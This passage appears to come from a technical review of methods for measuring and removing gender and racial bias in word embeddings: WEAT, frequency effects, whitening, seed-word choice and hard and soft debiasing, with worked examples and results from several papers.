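In a companion experiment in *Investigating the Frequency Distortion of Word Embeddings*, Valentini, Sosa and colleagues (2022) randomly deleted sentences containing "he" from ordinary text until about 10,000 occurrences remained, a thousandfold cut. "She" stayed almost as common as before, and the surviving sentences still described men in the same way. But in the new GloVe vectors, "war" and "battle" scored as more female than "hostess", and "lioness" could score as more male than "wrestler". With word2vec, only very frequent words shifted. The same happened when they changed the frequency of "european" and compared it with "african". The cut to "he" is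 far more extreme than the real gap between "he" and "she", but large gaps in frequency are normal for the names of ethnic minorities.

The race results are therefore the most exposed. For *Negative Associations in Word Embeddings Predict anti-Black Bias Across Regions* (2022), van Loon, Giorgi and colleagues trained vectors on tweets from 214 US metropolitan areas and ran the test with African American and European American names for each area. The scores at first looked meaningful, because areas with higher scores had more anti-Black bias on the Implicit Association Test (a correlation of 0.23) and in people's self-reported feelings (also 0.23). But those areas had less racial resentment in surveys, the opposite of what one would expect.

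Both patterns largely disappeared once van Loon and colleagues controlled for how rare Black names were in the tweets. The association with implicit bias fell to 0.06, and none of the five associations they studied remained significant. Name frequency explains the association with residential segregation less well, since it only weakened from −0.19 to −0.12. Their explanation is that people use positive words more often than negative ones, and that word vectors place rare words near other rare words. A rare name therefore ends up closer to the negative words, whatever people write about those who have it. Black names are rare in tweets from places where few Black people live, so the test indicates a prejudice there that may not be in the text.

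This means we shouldn't read the 1.41 for names as a pure measure of hostility. But it doesn't show that the score was only a frequency effect, because Caliskan-Islam and colleagues had removed the rarest African American names and their corpus was vastly larger.

### A correction from 2026

*Calibrating WEAT Against Anisotropy* (Ono, Ross and Saiki, 2026) corrects for a related problem. In many sets of vectors, most words point partly in the same direction, so even unrelated words look similar. The average cosine between two random words was 0.06 in Google's word2vec vectors, 0.19 in a GloVe set and 0.997 in GPT-2, an early language model. Differences along the shared direction then dominate the comparison.

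Their correction is called whitening. It subtracts the average vector μ from each word and rescales the space so that the vectors vary equally in all directions:

z = Σ^(−1/2) (x − μ)

Here x is the original vector, and Σ is the covariance matrix, which describes how much the vectors vary in each direction. Ono and colleagues ran ten standard tests on seven models before and after whitening. Of the 70 results, 12 lost statistical significance and 10 gained it. Most of these changes were in models that compute a new vector for each occurrence of a word. In word2vec and GloVe, 4 of the 20 results lost significance and none gained it.

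The association of men's names with careers and women's names with family hardly changed, going from 1.72 to 1.63 in GloVe and from 1.89 to 1.81 in word2vec. The longer race test fell from 0.95 to 0.24 in GloVe and was no longer significant in either set. (The GloVe score starts at 0.95 rather than 1.41 because this GloVe set is smaller than the one from 2016.) The two tests with résumé names weakened but stayed significant. In word2vec, the tests of mathematics and science against the arts also lost significance.

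Whitening seems right for GloVe, because it raised the correlation between cosine similarity and people's ratings of word similarity from 0.48 to 0.59 on one standard set of word pairs. For word2vec, the correlation on the same set fell slightly, from 0.69 to 0.66, so the whitened scores are not clearly better there. Ono and colleagues recommend checking for a common direction before any test that relies on cosines, and reporting the scores with and without whitening. *Fine-Tuning Strategy, Not Just Data* (2026), another audit, of models for recruitment software, adds estimates of variance to its association scores.

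### Short lists

Ethayarajh and colleagues also showed that the effect size becomes meaningless when each target list has only one word. Call the two scores s₁ and s₂. Their average lies halfway between them, so each is |s₁ − s₂| / 2 away from it, and that is also the standard deviation. The effect size is therefore

d = (s₁ − s₂) / (|s₁ − s₂| / 2)

which is always 2 or −2. In one of their examples, comparing "dog" with "cat", a difference of 0.001 gives the maximum effect size.

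They then compared "door" with "curtain" and changed only the attribute words:

| Attribute words | Test statistic | Effect size | p-value | Conclusion |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| masculine and feminine | 0.021 | 2.0 | 0 | "door" is more male |
| girlish and boyish | −0.042 | −2.0 | 0.5 | inconclusive |
| woman and man | 0.071 | 2.0 | 0 | "door" is more female |

Two target words can be divided in only two ways, so the p-value can only be 0 or 0.5. Ethayarajh and colleagues describe the p-values of 0 as highly significant, but listing "boyish" before "girlish" would turn the inconclusive result into a significant one.

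Caliskan-Islam and colleagues never used single words, because they considered them too noisy. Longer lists reduce the noise. If one divides 2n words at random into two lists of n, the standard deviation of the effect size is 2 / √(2n − 1), which is 2 for single words, 0.52 for lists of eight and 0.29 for lists of 25. An effect size of 0.5 is therefore ordinary for a random division into lists of eight. The 1.81 for careers and family is 3.5 standard deviations from zero, and the 1.41 for names is more than five. The proof about single words does not cast doubt on those results, but it is a good reason to ignore modest effect sizes from short lists.

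Dobrzeniecka and Urbaniak (2023), in *A Bayesian approach to uncertainty in word embedding bias estimation*, object that each word's score is already an average, which hides how much the individual cosines vary. They recommend looking at the separate similarities and including neutral words for comparison, since without them one can't tell whether a similarity of 0.14 to a stereotype is high. In their Reddit vectors, the closest words to "priest" were ordinary descriptions of people, not the religious stereotypes under test.

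A low effect size is hard to interpret too. Suppose X contains "nurse" and "engineer", and Y contains "midwife" and "mechanic". All four words may be strongly associated with one gender or the other, but if the two lists have the same average association, the effect size is 0. *Semantic Properties of cosine based bias scores for word embeddings* (2024) proves this in general. *The SAME score* (2022) rightly warns that low effect sizes mean little, so a low score doesn't prove that debiasing worked. Its claim that high effect sizes are a certain sign of bias is too strong, given the effects of word frequency.

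### Which words to choose

The door and curtain example is artificial, but the choice of words can also change a conclusion when the lists are longer. For *Bad Seeds*, Antoniak and Mimno (2021) collected 178 lists of seed words (the words that stand for a group or an idea) from 18 well-known papers. In one test, they used six published lists of female words to measure how close those words were to unpleasant words in reviews of romance novels and in reviews of history books and biographies. Some lists showed no clear difference between the genres, and others showed a large one. A researcher who tried only one list would not know whether another would give a different result.

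Some word lists contain the same prejudice they are used to detect. A list for ugliness includes "fat" and "wrinkled", and one for domestic work includes "mom". Two lists of surnames, one for Black Americans and one for white Americans, both include "Harris" and "Robinson". Seven of the 18 papers reused lists from earlier research on bias, sometimes with little checking.

The unpleasant words in the 2016 race tests have a similar problem, because they include "jail" and "poverty". News reports on imprisonment and poverty could put a group's names close to those words without expressing any dislike of the group. The shorter list has no such words and consists of "agony", "terrible", "horrible", "nasty", "evil", "war", "awful" and "failure". Using it with the same résumé names lowered the effect size only from 1.50 to 1.28, so most of the association does not depend on the words for social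 problems in the longer list.

Antoniak and Mimno advise researchers to find out where a list came from, compare it with alternatives, check the frequency of its words and publish it in full. Valentini, Sosa and colleagues add that the words in the two attribute lists should have similar average frequencies where possible.

### Whether training makes stereotypes stronger

Ethayarajh and colleagues proposed a replacement for WEAT called the relational inner product association. It is the projection score that Bolukbasi and colleagues used for occupations, except that the vectors keep their original lengths. For the pair "man" and "woman", the formula is

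β(w) = w · (man − woman) / ‖man − woman‖

"Man" and "woman" are not scaled separately, so their frequencies no longer distort the comparison the way they do with cosines. With several word pairs, one can use the main direction that their differences share.

The measure's main advantage is that one can also calculate it from the text. If word2vec vectors matched the corpus statistics perfectly, β(w) would equal

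C · log [ P(w near man) / P(w near woman) ]

where C is a number that depends only on the pair. The right-hand side needs nothing but counts, so any gap between the two values must come from training.

Pairs often don't form good analogies with each other, and when they don't, the choice of pair affects the result. The ten pairs that Zhang and colleagues tried gave conflicting results for most occupations. The measure also has no significance test, because the vectors don't include how many occurrences an association is based on.

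Ethayarajh and colleagues trained word2vec on Wikipedia and averaged the score over ten gendered pairs. Negative values are female, and the last three rows give the average size of the lean, whichever way it goes:

| Word or group | In the text | In the vectors |
| --- | --- | --- |
| nurse | −0.190 | −1.047 |
| housekeeper | −0.132 | −0.927 |
| doctor | −0.135 | −0.059 |
| architect | −0.063 | 0.162 |
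| 68 stereotyped words | 0.253 | 0.450 |
| 164 gender-specific words | 0.231 | 0.522 |
| 200 randomly chosen other words | 0.125 | 0.119 |

Training left the random words about as gendered as before on average, though individual words moved in both directions. It made the stereotyped words much more gendered. "Nurse" and "doctor" were almost equally female by direct counts, perhaps because writers mention a doctor's gender mainly when she is a woman, but they are far apart in the vectors.

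The likely cause is second-order association, the effect of shared contexts that Rekabsaz and colleagues traced for "nurse". A few hundred numbers per word cannot reproduce every co-occurrence count in the corpus, so words that appear in similar contexts end up closer together than their direct co-occurrence would justify. A word like "speed" has no neighbours like "midwife" to shift its vector in this way.

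The evidence that training amplifies some stereotypes is fairly good, though the exact factor for "nurse", about 5.5, is less certain. Ethayarajh and colleagues had to estimate the constants in C, and a wrong value would make every word look amplified, but the 200 random words showed no increase. The stereotyped words came from the 2016 analogies, which Bolukbasi and colleagues had selected for their strong lean in Google's vectors, so their large lean is partly a result of that selection. Selection probably explains only part of the increase, however, because random errors in Google's vectors would not reappear in vectors trained on Wikipedia.

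### Which measure answers which question

| Question | Measure | Precautions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Do two groups of words differ in their closeness to two ideas? | WEAT | Use long lists of similar frequency, try alternative lists, and report results with and without whitening |
| Does one word lean towards a group? | One-word score or relational inner product | Compare with neutral words and try several pairs |
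| Does the text itself link a word with a group? | Ratio of co-occurrence counts | Use several words for each group, since counts miss synonyms |
| Did training strengthen the link? | Relational inner product, calculated from the vectors and from the text | Requires the original corpus |
| Do the vectors reflect a fact about society? | Correlation with official statistics | Does not reveal exaggeration |
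| Did debiasing remove a stereotype? | None of these alone | A low score can hide words that still lean |
| Will a program treat people unfairly? | None of these | Test the program itself |

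## Finding the gender direction and removing it

Hard debiasing assumes that one direction in the vector space accounts for most of the difference between female and male words. Bolukbasi and colleagues find that direction from pairs such as "she" and "he", and list the words that should keep their gender. They subtract the gender component from every other word, then make the two words in each gendered pair mirror images of each other. Benjamin Schmidt had proposed a simpler projection in 2015, which removed gender from the whole vocabulary.

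### Ten pairs that are not parallel

No single pair of words measures gender cleanly. "Man", for example, is also an exclamation, a verb (as in "man the station") and an old word for people in general. Bolukbasi and colleagues therefore combined ten pairs and tested each against human judgement. Crowd workers suggested words that are female or male by definition, such as "waitress" and "menswear", and words with a female or male stereotype, such as "sewing" and "football". For each kind, the researchers kept the 50 most common female suggestions and the 50 most common male ones. They counted how often each pair sorted these words correctly, for example by placing "waitress" closer to "she" than to "he".

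| Pair | Correct for definitions | Correct for stereotypes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| she, he | 92% | 89% |
| her, his | 84% | 87% |
| woman, man | 90% | 83% |
| Mary, John | 75% | 87% |
| herself, himself | 93% | 89% |
| daughter, son | 93% | 91% |
| mother, father | 91% | 85% |
| gal, guy | 85% | 85% |
| girl, boy | 90% | 86% |
| female, male | 84% | 75% |

On average, a word pair identifies the expected gender of 88 percent of words gendered by definition, such as "waitress," and 86 percent of words gendered by stereotype, such as "sewing." Because the gender direction does not distinguish definitions from stereotypes, the method needs a separate list of words to leave unchanged.

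Zhang and colleagues found that the ten gender differences, such as "grandmother" minus "grandfather" and "gal" minus "guy", had an average cosine of 0.5 with one another, which corresponds to an angle of 60 degrees. If gender changed every word's vector in the same way, the differences would be equal and therefore parallel. They are still far more aligned than chance would produce, since the differences between randomly chosen words had an average cosine of 0.00, with a standard deviation of 0.09.

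Bolukbasi and colleagues give three reasons why different word pairs give different gender directions. First, each pair has its own biases. For example, "babysit" is much closer to "grandmother" than to "grandfather", by more than one would expect from the other pairs. Second, some words have another meaning, as when a legislator "grandfathers" a regulation by exempting existing cases from it. Third, any corpus is finite, so the word counts contain random errors. The choice of pair affects which gender an occupation leans toward. When Zhang and colleagues replaced "man" and "woman" with "king" and "queen", 91 of 320 occupations switched from one gender to the other.

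### Principal component analysis

Principal component analysis finds the direction along which a set of vectors varies most. To apply it to gendered pairs, one takes the midpoint of each pair and subtracts it from both words. A pair x and y then leaves two opposite vectors, (x − y)/2 and (y − x)/2, and whatever the two words have in common disappears. The first principal component is the vector g of length 1 that makes this sum as large as possible:

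Σ [(xᵢ − yᵢ) · g]²

The second component does the same among all directions at right angles to the first, and so on. Dividing each component's sum by the total squared length of the differences gives the share of the variance that the component explains.

Suppose three pairs have the differences (1, 0), (0.8, 0.6) and (0.8, −0.6). All three point mostly along the first axis. The squared coordinates add up to 1 + 0.64 + 0.64 = 2.28 along the first axis and 0.72 along the second, so the first component is (1, 0) and explains 76 percent of the variance.

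The centring is easy to get wrong. One passage of the 2016 paper applies the analysis directly to the ten differences, but its formal algorithm centres each pair first. According to a note in the source code of Responsibly, a Python toolkit for auditing bias, the researchers' own program centres the pairs too. Standard software begins by subtracting the average of its inputs. If the inputs are the differences, this removes what the pairs share. In the example, the average is (0.867, 0), and subtracting it leaves (0.133, 0), (−0.067, 0.6) and (−0.067, −0.6). The main direction then becomes (0, 1), along which the pairs differ. Centring each pair first avoids this because its two halves cancel out, so the average is already zero.

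The gender direction depends on how the seed words are paired as well as on which words are used. *[Re] Badder Seeds* (2022), a replication of work on seed words, found that the direction no longer captured gender after the words were shuffled into different pairs.

Responsibly's *Demo* reruns the analysis on Google's full set of vectors. The first three components explain 60.5, 12.7 and 9.9 percent of the variance. For fastText, a set of vectors from Facebook, the first two explain 53.1 and 18.4 percent. These figures fit the average cosine of 0.5. If ten differences had equal lengths and every pair of them had a cosine of 0.5, the first component would explain (1 + 9 × 0.5)/10, or 55 percent. If they were at right angles to each other, each component would explain 10 percent.

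*Attenuating Bias in Word Vectors* (2019) found a similar result with vectors trained on Wikipedia. One direction stood out among the gendered pairs but none did among random pairs, so the paper concluded that there is roughly one important gender direction.

That still leaves some 40 percent of the variance in Google's vectors outside the first component, and the method treats it as noise. Removing more components does not seem to help much. Kresin, Dieffi and Caspi (2026) tried it on GloVe, word2vec and fastText vectors in *What Does Debiasing Really Remove?* They report that the first component explains about 48 percent of the variance and the first five together explain nearly 80 percent. Removing the first brought the average lean of gender-neutral words close to zero, and removing the others reduced it almost no further. WEAT scores fell more slowly and sometimes rose again as more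 components were removed. Each removal also moved the vectors further from their original positions, and words tended to lose more of their original nearest neighbours.

### Which words keep their gender

Since far fewer words are gender-specific than gender-neutral, Bolukbasi and colleagues listed the gender-specific ones and treated all the rest as neutral.

The researchers searched the definitions of their 26,377 words in WordNet, an electronic dictionary, for terms such as "female", "man", "sister" and "husband". This produced several hundred candidates, from which they picked the clear cases by hand. They excluded "mating", even though its definition mentions a male and a female. They also excluded clothes such as "vest", because people of any gender can wear them. When in doubt, they meant to count a word as neutral. The final list had 218 words.

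The list doesn't follow that rule strictly. It includes "beard" and "estrogen", although Bolukbasi and colleagues mention that some women have beards and that men have small amounts of estrogen. It also includes "deer", "lion", "feminism", "barbershop", "handyman", "diva", "maid" and "housewife". They acknowledge that the choice of words is subjective and recommend adapting it to the application.

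To cover all 3 million entries in Google's vectors, they trained a linear support vector machine, a classifier that separates two groups of vectors with a flat boundary. They trained it to distinguish the 218 words from the rest of the 26,377, then used it to label the remaining entries. This added 6,231 words, for a total of 6,449.

The paper's measures of the classifier's accuracy give very different impressions. Plain accuracy was well over 99 percent, but labeling every word neutral would also score 99.2 percent. Balanced accuracy, which gives the two groups equal weight, was about 95 percent. That could still mean many mistakes, because a classifier that correctly labeled 95 percent of each group would find 207 of the 218 gender-specific words but mislabel some 1,300 neutral ones. The researchers also got the 95 percent figure from a reweighted version of the classifier, not the one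 that produced the list.

The F-score is more informative here. It combines precision (the share of words labelled gender-specific that really are) with recall (the share of gender-specific words that the classifier finds). The score was only 0.627. If precision and recall were equal, more than a third of the words labelled gender-specific would be labelled wrongly.

A neutral word wrongly included on the list of gender-specific words keeps its stereotype, and a gender-specific word left off the list loses part of its meaning. Ethayarajh and colleagues found "wolf_cub" and "Au_Lait" on the published list, and Responsibly found "teenager". Ethayarajh and colleagues also say that "godfather" is missing, but it is among the 218 words printed in the 2016 paper, so the published file may differ from the paper.

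Ethayarajh and colleagues then tested the list on analogies that the 2016 crowd workers had rated, using vectors trained on Wikipedia. They called an analogy strong if the difference between its two words had a gender component of at least 0.5, and checked which ones survived debiasing. They compared the list with a rule of their own that needs no list. It uses two directions: b, the main direction of pairs such as "man" and "woman", and b′, the main direction of stereotyped pairs such as "doctor" and "midwife". The rule debiases a word w only if

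|w · b| < |w · b′|

In other words, a word keeps its gender component unless it leans further along the stereotype direction than along the gender direction.

| Which words to debias | Strong appropriate analogies kept | Strong stereotyped analogies kept |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All words not on the 2016 list | 16.5% | 80.0% |
| Words that meet the two-direction rule | 94.9% | 36.7% |

If the spared words had been chosen at random, the two kinds of analogy would have survived at roughly equal rates, so the list did worse than chance in this test. Bolukbasi and colleagues, however, report about as many appropriate analogies after debiasing as before. The two results are not directly comparable, because they generated a new set of pairs from the debiased Google vectors, while Ethayarajh and colleagues followed existing analogies. The rule also has an advantage in this test because it learns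 its second direction from stereotyped analogies, apparently from the same collection as the test. It might do less well on other kinds of stereotype, and even here more than a third of the stereotyped analogies survived. Still, both groups subtract the direction in the same way, so the gap between the rows must come from the choice of words.

### Neutralizing and equalizing

The neutralize step subtracts the gender component from each neutral word w and scales the result back to length 1:

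w′ = [w − (w · g)g] / ‖w − (w · g)g‖

The equalize step applies to gendered pairs. For a pair x and y, let μ be the midpoint (x + y)/2, and let ν be the midpoint without its gender component:

ν = μ − (μ · g)g

The new vectors are

x′ = ν + √(1 − ‖ν‖²) g
y′ = ν − √(1 − ‖ν‖²) g

where x is whichever of the two words lay further towards the female end. Both words now have the same non-gender part, ν. The square root gives them length 1 again and places them at equal distances on either side of zero.

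Here is a small example with three-number vectors and the gender direction g = (1, 0, 0):

| Word | Before | After | Similarity to "nurse" before | Similarity to "nurse" after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| nurse | (0.6, 0.8, 0) | (0, 1, 0) | 1 | 1 |
| she | (0.8, 0.6, 0) | (0.714, 0.7, 0) | 0.96 | 0.70 |
| he | (−0.6, 0.8, 0) | (−0.714, 0.7, 0) | 0.28 | 0.70 |

"Nurse" has a gender component of 0.6. Subtracting it leaves (0, 0.8, 0), and scaling this to length 1 gives (0, 1, 0). The midpoint of "she" and "he" is (0.1, 0.7, 0), and removing its gender component gives ν = (0, 0.7, 0). The gender component of each of the two new vectors has size √(1 − 0.49), or about 0.714.

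The similarities come out equal for any neutral word and any equalized pair. After neutralizing, w′ · g = 0. Therefore

w′ · x′ = w′ · ν + √(1 − ‖ν‖²) (w′ · g) = w′ · ν

and the same calculation for y′, with a minus sign in front of the square root, also gives w′ · ν. Since all the vectors have length 1, the dot products are cosines, so w′ is equally similar to both words. It is also equally far from both, since the distance between vectors of length 1 depends only on their cosine.

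The proof covers only equalized pairs. As Ethayarajh and colleagues point out, debiasing a word with respect to "man" and "woman" does not guarantee that it is unbiased with respect to "policeman" and "policewoman", because the two differences may not be parallel. They recommend removing every direction that the defining pairs span, instead of only the main one. They also recommend leaving the vectors at their original lengths, because length carries information about the corpus that scaling destroys.

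### Side effects of equalizing

Equalizing has a large effect on the gendered words themselves. These are some of the leans in Google's vectors before and after, from Responsibly's rerun, with positive numbers for female:

| Pair | Before | After |
| --- | --- | --- |
| she, he | 0.47, −0.36 | 0.44, −0.44 |
| queen, king | 0.35, −0.15 | 0.43, −0.43 |
| female, male | 0.28, 0.08 | 0.34, −0.34 |
| convent, monastery | 0.26, 0.01 | 0.42, −0.42 |
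| husbands, wives | 0.26, 0.08 | 0.40, −0.40 |

"King" becomes almost three times as male as it was, and "monastery" goes from neutral to strongly male. This happens because the formula leaves the two words in each pair at least as far apart as before but makes them identical except in gender. Any other difference between them, such as in how people use them, therefore becomes a difference in gender.

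"Male" originally leaned slightly female, which Bolukbasi and colleagues speculate is due to phrases like "male nurse". Because of this lean, the formula measures each word from the pair's midpoint. If it had stretched each word's own gender component instead, "male" and "female" would both have ended up on the female side with identical vectors.

The last row of the table shows a fault that the midpoint doesn't fix. "Husbands" leaned further towards "she" than "wives" did, presumably because writers often mention husbands when they write about women. Equalizing keeps the two words in that order and pushes them apart, so "husbands" becomes strongly female and "wives" strongly male. The same happened to "ex-boyfriend" and "ex-girlfriend". Both pairs appear the wrong way round among the analogies in the 2016 paper, for example "she is to husbands as he is to wives". Seven of the ten workers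 accepted each analogy, perhaps because they took the first to mean that a woman has a husband. The fault doesn't affect "nurse", which is equally close to both words in each pair, but a program that uses the vectors to work out the gender of "husbands" would get it wrong.

Equalizing also erases differences in meaning that have nothing to do with gender. A program that predicts text should assign a higher probability to "to grandfather a regulation" than to "to grandmother a regulation", but equalizing removes that distinction from the vectors. The benefit is that "babysit" becomes as close to "grandfather" as to "grandmother". Bolukbasi and colleagues recommend equalizing for applications where neutral words should be no closer to one word of such a pair than to the other.

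### Removing only part of the component

Their alternative, soft debiasing, looks for a compromise. It multiplies every word vector by a single matrix T, and chooses T to make this quantity as small as possible:

‖(TW)ᵀ(TW) − WᵀW‖² + λ‖(TN)ᵀ(TB)‖²

W is a table of all the word vectors, N is a table of the neutral ones, and B is the gender direction. The first term measures how much T changes the dot products between words, and the second measures how much of the gender direction remains in the neutral words. The parameter λ (lambda) sets the balance between the two terms, and Bolukbasi and colleagues used 0.2. With a vocabulary of 400,000 words, the first term would require a 400,000-by-400,000 table of dot products, but they show that the problem reduces to a 300-by-300 matrix.

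The paper's statement that a very large λ gives the same result as hard debiasing is true only for the neutral words. Soft debiasing applies the same matrix to every word, and the neutral words span all 300 dimensions, so a matrix that removes the gender direction from all of them must also remove it from "queen" and "father". In practice, soft debiasing reduced stereotyped analogies less than hard debiasing did.

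Sugino and Itoh (2025), in *Visualization for interactively adjusting the de-bias effect of word embedding*, let the user choose how much of the gender component to remove from each group of words. Their formula adds a strength θ (theta) between 0 and 1 to the usual subtraction:

w′ = w − θ(w · g)g

A value of 0 leaves the word's vector unchanged, and a value of 1 removes the whole component. Sugino and Itoh applied this to Japanese vectors trained on Wikipedia, and sorted the nouns into entertainment, science, politics, sports and business. To check how much meaning a word had lost, they found the word whose original vector was closest to its new one and had a BERT-based classifier assign that word to a category.

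| Setting | Accuracy of the categories |
| --- | --- |
| No debiasing | 0.949 |
| Full removal for all words | 0.855 |
| Separate strength for each category | 0.933 |

The adjusted strengths were 0.7 for politics and business, 0.8 for science, and 0.9 for sports and entertainment. These strengths give better accuracy, but words about politics and business keep 30 percent of their gender component.

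The loss under full removal is surprisingly large. A word with a lean of 0.1 still has a cosine of 0.995 with its old vector after the subtraction, so the search for the closest original word should nearly always return the word itself. Something about these vectors or the search may have exaggerated the loss. Sugino and Itoh charted the effect of different strengths of removal, but had not built an interactive tool for adjusting the strength because the calculations were too slow.

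### Measuring direct and indirect bias

Bolukbasi and colleagues define the direct bias of a set of vectors as the average lean of its neutral words, ignoring whether they lean female or male:

DirectBias = (1/|N|) Σ |cos(w, g)|ᶜ

|N| is the number of neutral words, and the exponent c sets how strict the measure is. With c = 0, any lean at all counts as 1, which would suit a case like the search for doctoral students, where even a slight preference is unacceptable. With c = 1, each word counts in proportion to its lean. On that setting, 327 occupations had a direct bias of 0.08 in Google's vectors.

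The paper gives no baseline, but random vectors provide a rough one. If 300-number vectors pointed in random directions, their average lean along any fixed line would be about √(2/(300π)), or 0.046. The occupations' average lean is larger than that, but less than twice as large. The occupations' average also combines words like "nurse" with many that hardly lean at all.

Responsibly's rerun gave 0.073 before hard debiasing and about a billionth afterwards. This confirms that the program works, but it isn't independent evidence that the stereotypes are gone, because the measure uses the same direction g that the method removed.

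To estimate the indirect bias between two neutral words, Bolukbasi and colleagues remove the gender component from both, scale them back to length 1, and see how much their similarity changes. If w⊥ and v⊥ are the words without their gender components, the measure is

β(w, v) = [w · v − (w⊥ · v⊥) / (‖w⊥‖ ‖v⊥‖)] / (w · v)

Suppose g is again (1, 0, 0), w is (0.6, 0.8, 0) and v is (0.6, 0.48, 0.64). The similarity of w and v is 0.36 + 0.384 = 0.744. Without the gender component it is 0.384 / (0.8 × 0.8) = 0.6. The difference is 0.144, so gender accounts for 0.144 / 0.744, or about 19 percent of the original similarity. This percentage is unreliable when the original similarity is close to zero, because the formula divides by it.

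The paper's example compares "softball" with "football". The researchers subtracted the vector for "football" from the one for "softball" and projected all the occupations onto the difference. These were the five most extreme occupations at each end, with the share of each one's similarity to the sport that the measure attributes to gender:

| Position | Softball, before | Softball, after | Football, before | Football, after |
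| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | pitcher (−1%) | pitcher | footballer (2%) | footballer |
| 2 | bookkeeper (20%) | infielder | businessman (31%) | cleric |
| 3 | receptionist (67%) | major leaguer | pundit (10%) | vice chancellor |
| 4 | registered nurse (29%) | bookkeeper | maestro (42%) | lecturer |
| 5 | waitress (35%) | investigator | cleric (2%) | midfielder |

"Pitcher" and "footballer" stay first in their lists because they belong to the two sports. "Receptionist", "registered nurse" and "waitress" drop out of the softball list, and two baseball terms, "infielder" and "major leaguer", come in. This is a clear improvement, but "bookkeeper" only falls from second place to fourth. Bookkeeping has no obvious connection with softball, yet in Responsibly's rerun the word still had a projection of 0.10 towards "softball", down from 0.18.

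### The 2016 results

For their main test, Bolukbasi and colleagues ran their analogy generator again on the debiased vectors and had ten workers rate the top 150 pairs. The share of stereotyped pairs fell from 19 percent to 6 percent. Those figures match a cut-off of six workers judging a pair stereotyped, although the paper gives the cut-off as five. With a cut-off of five, the share falls from 25 percent to 9 percent, which leaves 13 stereotyped pairs.

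All 13 remaining pairs contain a word from the list of 218. They include "hostess" with "bartender", "ballerina" with "dancer", "maid" with "housekeeper" and "dictator" with "strongman". The method deliberately did not remove gender from "hostess", "ballerina", "maid" and "strongman". A stricter list would probably have removed most of these pairs.

The generator could hardly have found any other kind of stereotype, since it looks for differences parallel to "she" minus "he". After equalizing, "she" minus "he" points exactly along g, and the difference between any two neutralized words is at right angles to g, so every such pair scores zero, including "sewing" and "carpentry". The same happens in Responsibly's rerun, where the scores are down to a few hundred-millionths by the 120th pair and the pairs include "April" with "June" and "bought" with "rented".

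The fall from 19 to 6 percent shows that the method breaks the link between neutral words and the difference between "she" and "he", but not whether "sewing" still resembles other stereotypically female words. The same applies to the answer to "he is to doctor as she is to what?", which changed from "nurse" to "physician". Once every neutral word is equally close to "she" and "he", those two words don't affect the choice among neutral words, so the answer is the one closest to "doctor".

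Debiasing did little harm to the vectors' general quality. The researchers tested this with two sets of human ratings of word similarity, known as RG and WS, and a standard set of analogy questions:

| Test | Before | Hard debiasing | Soft debiasing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Word similarity (RG) | 62.3 | 62.4 | 62.4 |
| Word similarity (WS) | 54.5 | 54.1 | 54.2 |
| Analogies | 57.0 | 57.0 | 56.8 |

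The results were just as stable for the full vocabulary of 3 million entries, where accuracy on the analogies stayed at 71.2 percent. In Responsibly's rerun, accuracy on another set of analogies fell only from 74.0 to 73.7 percent. The geometry makes such small changes expected. After neutralizing, a word with the typical occupation's lean of 0.08 has a cosine of 0.997 with its old vector, so its relations to most other words barely change. Bolukbasi and colleagues published their code and a hard-debiased copy of Google's vectors, so developers could replace the original file without retraining.

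The small size of the change also limits what it can achieve. If "receptionist" and "waitress" are close partly because of a stereotype, most of that closeness may survive because it lies outside the gender direction. Bolukbasi and colleagues did not measure how much indirect bias remained across the vocabulary. They had no correct answers to compare with, so they offered only the softball example as a promising sign.

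Their formula can't supply the missing figure, because β is zero once two words have no gender component left to remove, whatever they still have in common. Responsibly's rerun gives a β of practically zero for "bookkeeper" and "softball" after debiasing, even though "bookkeeper" is still among the five occupations closest to the softball end. *Nurse is Closer to Woman than Surgeon?* (2020) uses β to calculate the share of a word's nearest neighbours whose closeness to it is due to gender by more than a chosen threshold. This gives a figure for a whole neighbourhood instead of a single pair, but on hard-debiased vectors it too would be zero for neutral words if one calculated β from the new vectors alone.

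## Testing what remains after removal

Removing the gender direction changes how a word relates to "she" and "he" much more than how it relates to its neighbours. Suppose two neutral words have a cosine similarity of 0.60 and each leans 0.3 towards "she", which is a strong lean. The shared lean contributes 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09 to their similarity. Subtracting it leaves 0.51, and each word keeps a squared length of 1 − 0.09 = 0.91. After scaling back to length 1, the similarity is

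(0.60 − 0.09) / 0.91 ≈ 0.56

For any two words with similarity s and leans a and b, the new similarity is

(s − ab) / √((1 − a²)(1 − b²))

If two words both have the average occupation's lean of 0.08, removing the gender component lowers a similarity of 0.60 only to 0.597. But if two words have little in common besides gender, with a similarity of 0.15 and leans of 0.3, their similarity drops to 0.07, less than half. That is probably why the 2016 example of "receptionist" and "softball" looked promising. A word's nearest neighbours, however, have high similarities to it, so most of them remain its neighbours.

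Gonen and Goldberg (2019), in *Lipstick on a Pig*, built a series of experiments on this observation. They tested hard debiasing, applied to Google's vectors, and a version of GloVe that separates gender from the rest of a word's meaning during training. They concluded that both methods mostly hide gender bias instead of removing it.

### Gender-neutral GloVe

Zhao, Zhou and colleagues (2018), in *Learning Gender-Neutral Word Embeddings*, had two objections to hard debiasing. It relies on a classifier to pick out the neutral words, so the classifier's mistakes end up in the vectors. It also deletes gender information that fields such as medicine may need. Their method moves this information into the last number of each vector, which a user can keep or drop. Training makes this quantity as small as possible:

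J = J_G + 0.8 J_D + 0.8 J_E

J_G is the ordinary GloVe error. J_D falls as the last numbers of male words and female words move apart. J_E covers the neutral words:

J_E = Σ (v · w)²

Here w is a neutral word's vector without its last number, and v is the average difference between the vectors of male and female words, also without their last numbers. The sum is zero when every w is at right angles to v. The program recalculates v at the start of each pass through the data.

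Gender-neutral GloVe reduced the average lean of occupation words from 0.080 in ordinary GloVe to 0.052, while hard debiasing reduced it to 0.019. But gender-neutral GloVe better separated words gendered by definition from stereotypes. Zhao and colleagues tested each set of vectors on 440 groups of four word pairs, checking which pair best matched "he" and "she". The best match was the pair gendered by definition, such as "waiter" and "waitress", in 97.7 percent of groups for gender-neutral GloVe, 84.1 percent for hard-debiased GloVe and 80.2 percent for ordinary GloVe. Training had used most of these definitional pairs. On the 40 groups with definitional pairs that training had not used, the figures were 75, 25 and 57.5 percent, respectively. Accuracy on a standard set of analogies was slightly lower for gender-neutral GloVe than for ordinary GloVe, at 68.9 percent against 70.8 percent.

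### Recovering the old lean

Gonen and Goldberg measured how far each word leaned towards "he" or "she" in the original vectors, then tried to recover that lean from the debiased ones. They excluded the words each method treats as gendered, which left 26,189 words for Google's vectors and 47,698 for GloVe.

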